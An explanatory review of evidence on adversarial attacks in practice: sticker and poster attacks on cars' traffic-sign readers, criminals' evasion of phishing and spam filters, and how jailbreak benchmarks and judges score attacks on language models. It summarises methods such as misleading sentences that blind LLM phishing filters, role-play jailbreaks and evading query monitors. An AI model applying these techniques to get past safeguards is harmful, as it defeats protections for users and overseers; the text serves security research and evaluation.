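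The manufacturers' software is closed, so Wang and colleagues generated each attack on two public models and checked whether it transferred to the cars. They chose three attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already fooled models other than the ones they were designed on. The inventors had not released their code, so the team rebuilt all three and made versions for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. The three attacks, two source models and five pairings gave 30 combinations. The team tested each one in three drives at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, either before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

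The cars recognized every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two each kept C2 from detecting the stop sign in all three runs.

| Attack | Published success on unfamiliar models | Combinations that worked on the cars | Success on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 2 of 30 | 6.67% |

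The published scores did not even rank the attacks correctly. FTE had by far the highest score, and its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed on all four of these cars. One version of RP2, the attack with the lowest score, worked on C2 every time.

The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% arises partly because the published rates are mostly shares of video frames in which a model missed the sign, while the car rates are shares of whole drives. Three drives per combination is also very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail on all three drives one time in eight. Wang and colleagues reply that the system gets many chances to see the sign during each drive, so more runs would probably have gone the same way. That is plausible, and luck is unlikely to explain 84 failed drives, but any single 0% result could still come from an attack that works fairly often.

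### Spatial memorization

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited between 20 seconds and a minute before driving past where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Ordinary object-tracking software keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues call the longer storage spatial memorization, because the system drops the sign only when the car has passed its location.

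This makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose the car's approach contains n moments at which the system could detect and store a sign, and the attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work at every moment, while an appearing attack has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-p)^{n}$$

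With ten moments, the two results are far apart:

| Success at each moment (p) | Hiding a sign (n = 10) | Faking a sign (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 10 million | 89.3% |

For a 50% chance of success, the attacker needs p to be at least 93.3% to hide a sign but only 6.7% to fake one.

As with repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, independence is doubtful because the camera records the same sticker in the same light throughout the approach. If the attack always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, both formulas would reduce to p, so the true figures probably lie between p and the values in the table. Even without independence, hiding can never be easier than faking for the same pattern of successes, because an attack that works at every moment has also worked at least once.

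In practice p changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the distance d over which the system can normally detect a sign into k segments, and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack works in each one. Their metrics for a whole approach are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{k} f_i^{\,d/(kvt)}\qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(kvt)}$$

SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA is for appearing attacks. The car travels at speed v, and t is the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The car covers a distance vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains d/(vt) storage moments, which the exponent divides equally among the segments.

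The team recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on stop signs, both on the model each attack was designed for and on six unfamiliar models:

| Attack | Designed-for model, by frames | Designed-for model, SysHA | Unfamiliar models, by frames | Unfamiliar models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

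The average for unfamiliar models falls from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the rooftop result. SIB also has an appearing version, which looked weaker than the hiding version when the team counted frames. By the new metrics it is stronger, at 87.6% against the hiding version's 45.1% on the model the attack was designed for, and 64.2% against 12.4% on unfamiliar models.

These revised rates are rough because nobody outside the manufacturers knows t, the time a car takes to store a sign. The experiments showed only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values of t from 0.05 seconds to one second and over three speeds. The rates depend heavily on t. For RP2 at 30 mph on the model it was designed for, the formula gives about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if t is half a second.

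Spatial memorization also can't fully explain the rooftop results. C1 resisted all six attacks on it without storing signs, while C2, which did store them, was the only car that any attack beat. Much of the failure may simply be because the cars' recognition models differ from the public ones, so the attacks did not transfer.

The test speed may have made hiding a sign look harder than it is on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, and the seconds are independent, it has a 9% chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach at 5 mph and a 68% chance at 30 mph.

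### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A driver-assistance display can miss a sign without affecting how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had already used simulation to study whether a self-driving car would run the sign. They printed stop signs carrying the same three attacks, filmed them outdoors at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four recognition models detected them. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software.

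The most successful attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distances. But no attack made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The attacks worked best at long range, where the car did not yet need to detect the sign. The car needs about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph, and one model still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

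The detection rates also show that the 71.2% is a poor measure of the stickers' effect. It is a plain average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the model could not detect even an unaltered stop sign. A stop sign without stickers would have scored 66.4% by the same calculation.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which detection affects braking. The share of tests in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For FTE at 35 mph, that share rose from 0% to 100%, although the average rate of hiding the sign rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. An attacker who knows how the whole car works can therefore make it run the sign far more often than the published attacks did.

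The original result of zero also depended on the simulated car. With other settings for tracking and braking, the unimproved FTE attack caused violations in about 18% of runs. Another published attack, a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian, led to collisions in about 47% of runs before redesign and about 82% after it.

### Faking a sign

The rooftop tests covered only hiding attacks, so they did not test the prediction about fake signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested it on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to make posters that look like logos or street art but that recognition models classify as signs. They drove each car past a poster ten times per setup, clearing the system's memory between runs. In 97% of runs the car displayed the false sign,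 either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

This is much higher than 6.67%, and spatial memorization predicts a difference in that direction. But the newer attack is also better than the older ones. In a digital test on eight recognition models, it averaged 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for the appearing version of SIB. Ma and colleagues did not try to hide signs from the same two cars, so nobody can tell how much of the 97% is due to the cars' memory rather than the better attack.

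One detection is enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but in their simulation it had to come early to change how the car drove. A poster that the car read as a stop sign made it brake needlessly in all ten runs. Posters from previous appearing attacks never did, because the car recognised them only at close range, too late to act.

Ma and colleagues also assume an attacker who wants to avoid notice. They showed their images to 121 people, and 21% thought they were looking at a real sign. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could put up an ordinary stop sign.

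Some newer research still measures attack success on recognition models. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports success rates of up to 100% on models for German and American signs. Given the rooftop results, such a figure is weak evidence of how a car would respond.

### An attacker who can practise

Ningfei Wang, who led the rooftop study, told UC Irvine (2025) that an attacker needs only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer. Wang's team printed twelve altered signs and did not adjust any of them after a car ignored it. But a determined attacker could buy or rent a car of the target model and keep trying.

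An earlier track test shows how much attackers can gain by screening their altered signs first. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a car misread one speed limit as another. They generated about 1,500 altered signs, displayed them on a television, photographed them from various angles and ran the photographs through a second recognition model. About 100 passed, and the team chose by hand which of those to print. On a test track in the Negev desert, at 30 to 70 km/h, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The team had no access to the internals of the car's system and had not used the car to choose the signs.

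The 40% is not comparable with the 6.67% because it describes the altered signs that remained after a long selection, not typical ones. The two teams also defined success differently. If the car ignored a sign, Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, while Wang and colleagues would have counted it as a success. Morgulis and colleagues did count it as a success when the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute.

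Researchers at the security company McAfee developed an attack by testing it repeatedly on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera system. They started with several stickers designed in the laboratory and took them away one at a time, until a single short strip of tape was enough to make the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Its cruise control began to speed up before the driver braked. Access to the cars made the attack simpler and less conspicuous than the laboratory version, but in limited tests it did not fool a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera. McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the flaw in 2019 and described the work as "highly academic at this time".

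The 6.67% average is the wrong summary of the rooftop results for an attacker who can practise, because it includes attacks that such a person would discard. The threat-model-specific formula uses the best attack available, and the best attack on C2's stop-sign reader worked every time. An attacker would not need long to find it, since the team tested every sign on one car in a little over two hours. By that measure, one of the four cars failed, or one of the two that read stop signs. The average is more accurate for someone who puts a sticker on a street corner and waits for any car to pass.

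Even these counts rest on very few vehicles. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but they count every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and use one model to represent each brand. Because the cars are anonymized, other researchers can't repeat the test on C2 or check whether its manufacturer, which the team warned, has fixed the problem.

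### Interference on public roads

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a computed sticker or poster to fool a car's sign reader on a public road. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because when a hiding attack works, the dashboard shows no sign, and most drivers would either not notice or take it for an ordinary miss.

People do interfere with self-driving cars, but by cruder means. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has repeatedly stopped Waymo's driverless taxis. He pulls in front of a taxi, surrounds it with traffic cones and throws eggs at it (Tangermann, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, 2026). The cones work because the cars correctly recognise them and treat the space behind them as closed, so no test of recognition errors would have caught this.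 Waymo put its losses at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had been committed.

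## Phishing and spam filters attacked by criminals

In phishing, criminals imitate a trusted company, in an email or on a fake web page, to trick people into handing over passwords or card details. Email providers, browsers and social networks use machine learning to filter out phishing and spam. Criminals lose money whenever a filter works, so they try to get past these filters every day, and the companies have records of the methods they choose.

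*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to argue that criminals prefer simple tricks to the gradient-based attacks that researchers run on image classifiers. Some of the team worked at Meta and the security company Norton, so they could describe systems that outsiders rarely see.

### Facebook's four layers

Research on spam filters often assumes a single model that reads a post and immediately shows the sender whether it passed. Facebook's system, as the team described it in 2022, has four layers, and a spammer has to get through all of them:

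1. The automation layer checks whether a script is acting instead of a person. It blocks the rapid, repeated queries that most black-box attacks need.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself. Researchers usually attack the kind of model that works here.

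A blocked spammer can't tell which layer of filtering caught the post. The same post may lead to a ban, a puzzle to prove the sender is human, or no visible response, so the spammer learns little from each attempt.

Spam also earns little, because few people who see an advertisement for fake sunglasses buy them. Spammers therefore have to post in bulk, which the earlier layers detect. A patient spammer who imitated an ordinary user might get through, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect this to be rare because it would cost more than it earned. Their reasoning applies to spam but not to every fraud. Someone trying to steal one company's payroll needs only one message to succeed, so it can be worth spending weeks on it.

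### Pages that confused a commercial detector

To find out which tricks criminals use, the team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team then turned to a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to recognise copied logos and login forms. The company's analysts look at pages the detector is uncertain about.

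In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots, asking whether each page could be an adversarial example, and stopped when they had found 100. That took 4,600 pages. The others had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo. The 100 evasive pages used these techniques:

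| Technique | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several techniques. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-reading software for decades. Most of them also exceed the limits set in pixel-change benchmarks. Deleting a logo, for example, changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. The company would therefore have learned little about these pages from a robust accuracy score.

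The paper's title claims more than this sample can support. The researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. A good computed attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would see it. The sample therefore over-represents clumsy evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove how anyone made a particular page, but argue that a criminal with an easy method that works has no reason to use a harder one. That is a good argument about most criminals, but it doesn't rule out a skilled minority whose pages nobody caught.

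The company could look for that minority by checking a random sample of the pages its detector had passed. But if one page in 10,000 were a confident miss, analysts would have to examine about 30,000 pages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### A contest to fool seven detectors

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained the records of a 2021 contest. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter their code, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 10%. They could query the detectors as often as they liked and see the exact probabilities, which criminals usually can't. The organisers ranked teams by number of successful evasions, breaking ties by fewest queries. Four teams fooled every detector with every page.

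| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 | Two specialists using expert knowledge of web code |
| 2 | 343 | 41 | Expert knowledge |
| 3 | 608 | 12 | One person using expert knowledge |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

Expertise saved many queries but took time. If both winners worked for the whole contest, they spent 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the person in third place. They would have worked 72 extra days to save 288 queries, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a query is worth more than a quarter of a day's work to an attacker. The 84 days is an upper limit, because the winners submitted nothing until day 31 and nobody recorded what they did before then. Even so, a tester who counted only queries would conclude that the winners' attack took the least effort of the four, when it may have taken the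 most.

A detector can stop most attacks and still fail against the best attacker, as a similar contest in 2020 showed. Teams first built malware detectors, and others then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector stopped 77% of everything the attackers submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each program inside another file, a well-known trick that needed no gradients.

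### What researchers assume and what attackers can reach

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that met their selection criteria and appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% evaluated only neural networks, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. Only 5% considered malicious software, phishing or network intrusion, and 27% never mentioned cost. Together, the papers contain little evidence about the systems that criminals attack most, though this doesn't make any individual paper wrong.

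*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access. A white-box evasion attack requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders had both. For attacks that need no access to the model itself, the figure was 34.6%.

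When asked how many queries they allow, 36.5% of respondents said none, 15.6% said fewer than 100, and another 15.6% said they set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are too generous to the attacker. Their own figures weaken this conclusion, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and about 24% of respondents ran such a system.

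A limit of 100 queries may not protect a text filter. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested an automated attack that alters words in emails. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time against three of five simple classifiers, and needed an average of between 73 and 82 queries per email. Against the other two, it succeeded 38% and 57% of the time.

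The survey also relies on what employees know about their own systems, and outsiders sometimes have more access than a company intends. The email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the model and used the copy to design emails that the original let through.

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the system

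Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that academic tests favor the attacker, who may query the model undetected and without limit, while the defender may only improve the model. They object in particular to the argument by Athalye and colleagues that limits on an attacker's computing power are not meaningful.

One published attack targets software that looks for improper access to hospital records. It assumes the attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 requests a week. An attacker who had the technical staff's help to get the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

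Eykholt and colleagues then tested a simple defence outside the model, a monitor that raised an alarm at a series of nearly identical queries. Without the monitor, they attacked a robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier 100 times with a white-box method and 100 times with a black-box method, and every attack eventually succeeded. The monitor stopped 93 of the white-box attacks and 87 of the black-box ones. The black-box result is more useful because, with a complete copy of the model, a white-box attacker could prepare the image offline and send a single query.

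The attacker can evade this monitor by mixing in enough harmless queries, which brought the success rate back to almost 100%. The monitor is worthless under a general worst-case evaluation, but it has some value in a test that limits the attacker's budget, because the extra queries take time and perhaps money, and an attacker who mixes in too few is detected.

Attackers can also exploit parts of the system other than the classifier. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined phishing addresses that Japan's national computer emergency team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners often failed to retrieve the phishing content, which the researchers link to evasive tactics. The classifier's robustness doesn't matter if the scanner never receives the fraudulent page.

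### When robust training pays

Robust training costs money and makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company has to decide whether the attacks it prevents are worth it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple cost model for this decision. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The expected cost of errors per input is then

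$$C_{\text{ordinary}}=c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p$$

$$C_{\text{robust}}=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The first term in each line is the cost of mistakes on ordinary inputs. The second is the cost of attacks. Raff and his co-authors assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. Setting the two costs equal and rearranging gives the break-even point:

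$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer work, and the right side is the cost of the additional errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Ap. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, robust training may lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. The savings must also cover the extra expense of training.

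Suppose a company's filter checks a million pages a month with 95% accuracy, and 10,000 of those pages are attacks. A robust version would be 92% accurate and cost an extra $50,000 a month to train and maintain. An ordinary error costs $1. The table shows the monthly cost of errors under four sets of assumptions:

| Assumptions | Ordinary model | Robust model | Saving before the $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
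| A successful attack costs $1 | $59,500 | $80,000 | −$20,500 |
| A successful attack costs $10 | $149,500 | $87,200 | $62,300 |
| It costs $10, but robust training stops only half the attacks | $149,500 | $129,200 | $20,300 |
| It costs $10, but other measures cut attacks to 2,000 | $69,900 | $81,440 | −$11,540 |

Robust training pays only in the second case, where the company gains $12,300 a month. It would break even if each successful attack cost about $8.66.

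The last row is central to Raff and colleagues' argument. They recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a payment card to open an account, changing the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of its decisions. If these make attacks rare enough, a robust model is no longer worth the loss of accuracy. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models.

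Their model leaves out the problem in the third row. Training against small pixel changes may do little about a missing logo, so the assumption that robust training stops nearly every attack is very optimistic for phishing. The assumed three-point loss of accuracy may be optimistic too, given the 7.6-point gap that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10.

The attack rate, p, is the hardest number to obtain. About 2% of the uncertain pages that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed were evasive, which suggests roughly 200 among the 9,174, or at most about 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of pages overall. If all errors cost the same, a company with this attack rate should give up no more than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. But the estimate leaves out every page that fooled the detector completely, and those attacks cost the most.

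### Getting past the reader

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a filter. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed screenshots of real and fake pages to 470 people in two studies. Some of the fakes came from the 100 evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Yuan, Hao and colleagues made others by altering phishing pages until their own detector missed them.

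| Type of phishing page | Share of views in which people recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, made by criminals | 63% |
| Evasive, made by the researchers with added typos | 85% |
| Evasive, made by the researchers in three other ways | 50–56% |

The criminals' evasive pages fooled people 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary phishing pages, so this kind of evasion helps a criminal only if it gets pages past the filter at least a third more often. That is easy against a good filter. The researchers' detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, so an evasive page would need to get through only about 2.6% of the time instead of 2%. An evasive page with typos would need to get through about 6.5% of the time.

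Extra images at the bottom of the page, a visible password or a new background did not significantly change how well participants recognized phishing. A filter can therefore fail against changes that don't reduce the attacker's number of victims. These recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday life, because Yuan and colleagues told the participants to look for phishing.

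The results also cast doubt on attack success rates based only on whether an email gets past the filter. In the 2025 email tests, the attack altered 18% to 25% of the words when it beat the three weakest classifiers. If readers notice altered words in an email as easily as typos on a web page, many of the emails that got through would earn a criminal no money.

### If the cheap methods stop working

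Raff and colleagues accept that their advice is temporary. They expect that as companies close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort. They already recommend robust models for banks, governments and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Their formula treats p as fixed, but p will rise if criminals switch to attacking the model.

Recent work suggests that cheap methods still have a long way to go. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, calculated the cheapest way to get each phishing site past a detector. They used a standard collection of 11,055 websites, with 30 features recorded for each, such as the age of its web address and where its links lead. A change that a criminal could make within a day costs about one unit, and one that takes several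 weeks costs about four. The minimum evasion cost of a site x is

$$\mathrm{MEC}(x)=\min\{C(x\to x') : f(x')=\text{legitimate}\}$$

where C is the total cost of turning x into x′. This is the budgeted measure used in reverse.

In ordinary tests, all four types of model ranked a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one at least 97.9% of the time. Yet for each model, the median site needed changes totalling only two units to evade detection, and about 31% of sites needed only a single one-unit change. Three features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes in the attacks that required the fewest units.

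A more sophisticated model therefore barely helped the defender, because every model relied on the same easily altered features. Using mostly features that are slow to change helped somewhat. When Allagan and colleagues also assumed that attackers could not fully fake those features, between 17% and 19% of sites could not get past the more complex models at all. The remaining sites still needed a median of two units of effort, by the researchers' own estimates. The search also found the best possible changes, which a real criminal might miss.

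The effort that sophisticated attacks require also matters. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable pattern takes more work than computing an adversarial example. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within a few hours of their large-scale use if attackers lacked such a tool. Battista Biggio, a researcher who studies such attacks, replied that researchers had only meant to show that some model designs were much less secure than others, not to bypass a complete commercial product. Berlin's argument is weaker now because AI coding tools do much of this kind of engineering.

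Attackers also have new ways to evade filters built on language models. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested several AI systems on 100 phishing emails. Adding one sentence that misdescribed the email's purpose made Llama Guard 3, a classifier built for safety screening, miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught. The same sentence made the general-purpose language models miss 0% to 28%. An automated search for attacks on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, succeeded on 13 to 20 of 50 emails.

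These laboratory results make the July 2022 sample a poor guide to what criminals can now do, although they don't show what criminals are actually doing. A tester who based a new filter's threat model on that sample would include blurred logos but omit the added sentence and the automated search.

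## Jailbreak benchmarks and attack success rates

A language model can respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a useful answer or something in between, such as a vague story or instructions that would not work. Testers must decide which of these responses count as failures of the model's safeguards.

A jailbreak benchmark combines a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks and a judge, which is usually another AI model. Testers rewrite each request using an attack, send it to the model under test, and have the judge decide whether the attacker got what they wanted. The attack success rate is usually a share of requests, and a request counts if any attempt at it worked:

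$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1\le b\le B}J(q_i,\,y_{i,b})$$

Here qᵢ is one of n requests, yᵢ,b is the model's answer on attempt b, and B is the number of attempts the tester allows. J is 1 if the judge calls the answer a success for the attacker and 0 if not. This metric takes the worst case over only the attempts the tester made, rather than over every permitted input as the general metric for image classifiers did, so a weak set of attacks produces a low score.

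### From HarmBench to MLCommons

Many jailbreak studies use requests or judges from HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) or JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024). HarmBench contains 400 requests and a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. JailbreakBench contains 100 requests in ten categories and a fixed judge, and it publishes the attacks so that others can repeat a test.

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT because many apparently successful jailbreaks produced nothing an attacker could use. Their judge checks whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) set out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the score is

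$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A rambling answer with s = 2 and c = 3 scores 0.375, although a judge that only looked for refusals would count it as a complete success.

Developers can train their models on published requests and attacks, which raises scores without making the models more robust. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, keeps its attacks secret for this reason and to avoid helping attackers. Its testers send each request to the model as written, then send it again inside various jailbreaks. The "resilience gap" is the difference between the shares of unsafe answers, U:

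$$\mathrm{RG}=U_{\text{jailbreak}}-U_{\text{plain}}$$

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to test eight models whose weights anyone can download. They ran 12 attacks but left one out of the results because of a problem with the judge.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers, plain request | Unsafe answers, jailbreak | Resilience gap (points) |
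|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The lowest figures are based on very few answers. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.56% is three unsafe answers out of 192. The plain rates also depend on how the team chose the requests. It kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in an earlier trial, then favoured those that most models had handled safely.

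The overall gap comes almost entirely from the three smaller models, which averaged about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or answered in a form that the judge scored incorrectly.

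The gap can be negative because the benchmark averages over attacks. It could never be negative for an attacker who can choose what to send, because the plain request is always available. Role-play and template attacks, the most effective category, drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, almost twice the average. The team also fixed every attack in advance, after tuning them on three models, one of which was among the eight it tested. The score therefore reflects an attacker who picks a known jailbreak at random and tries it once. The benchmark does not cover retraining, though a more determined attacker could download any of these models and train it to stop refusing.

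The previous version, 0.5, covered 39 text models, whose safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 points under attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller drop in the newer version, 7.57 points, as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

### When success rates are comparable

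Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense only if the two probabilities are of the same kind and each test measures its own accurately. They draw an analogy to drug trials, where nobody would compare the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year survival rate on the old one.

Comparisons often break the first condition by allowing unequal numbers of attempts. In one published comparison, a method that varied a model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests and a gradient-based attack on 31%. But the settings method could pick from 392 answers to each request, while the gradient-based attack had only one. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

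Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers highly random, and got at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the sophisticated methods had scored below 60%.

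Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation. A model that answers such requests looks less safe than one that refuses them.

The rule for counting success can affect the attack success rate more than the choice of attack does. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three judges. The first judge counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is a general-purpose model following StrongREJECT's instructions.

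| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a rarely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers to translated requests and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, so the high scores were largely wrong. The third judge may also have made mistakes, since nobody labelled the other answers by hand. The study was small and did not test for statistical significance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 96% and 2.7%.

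### How far to trust the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes change a score. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successes. With one attempt per request, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and a judge labels each attack a success or a failure. On the first model, the judge labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks much safer, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both.

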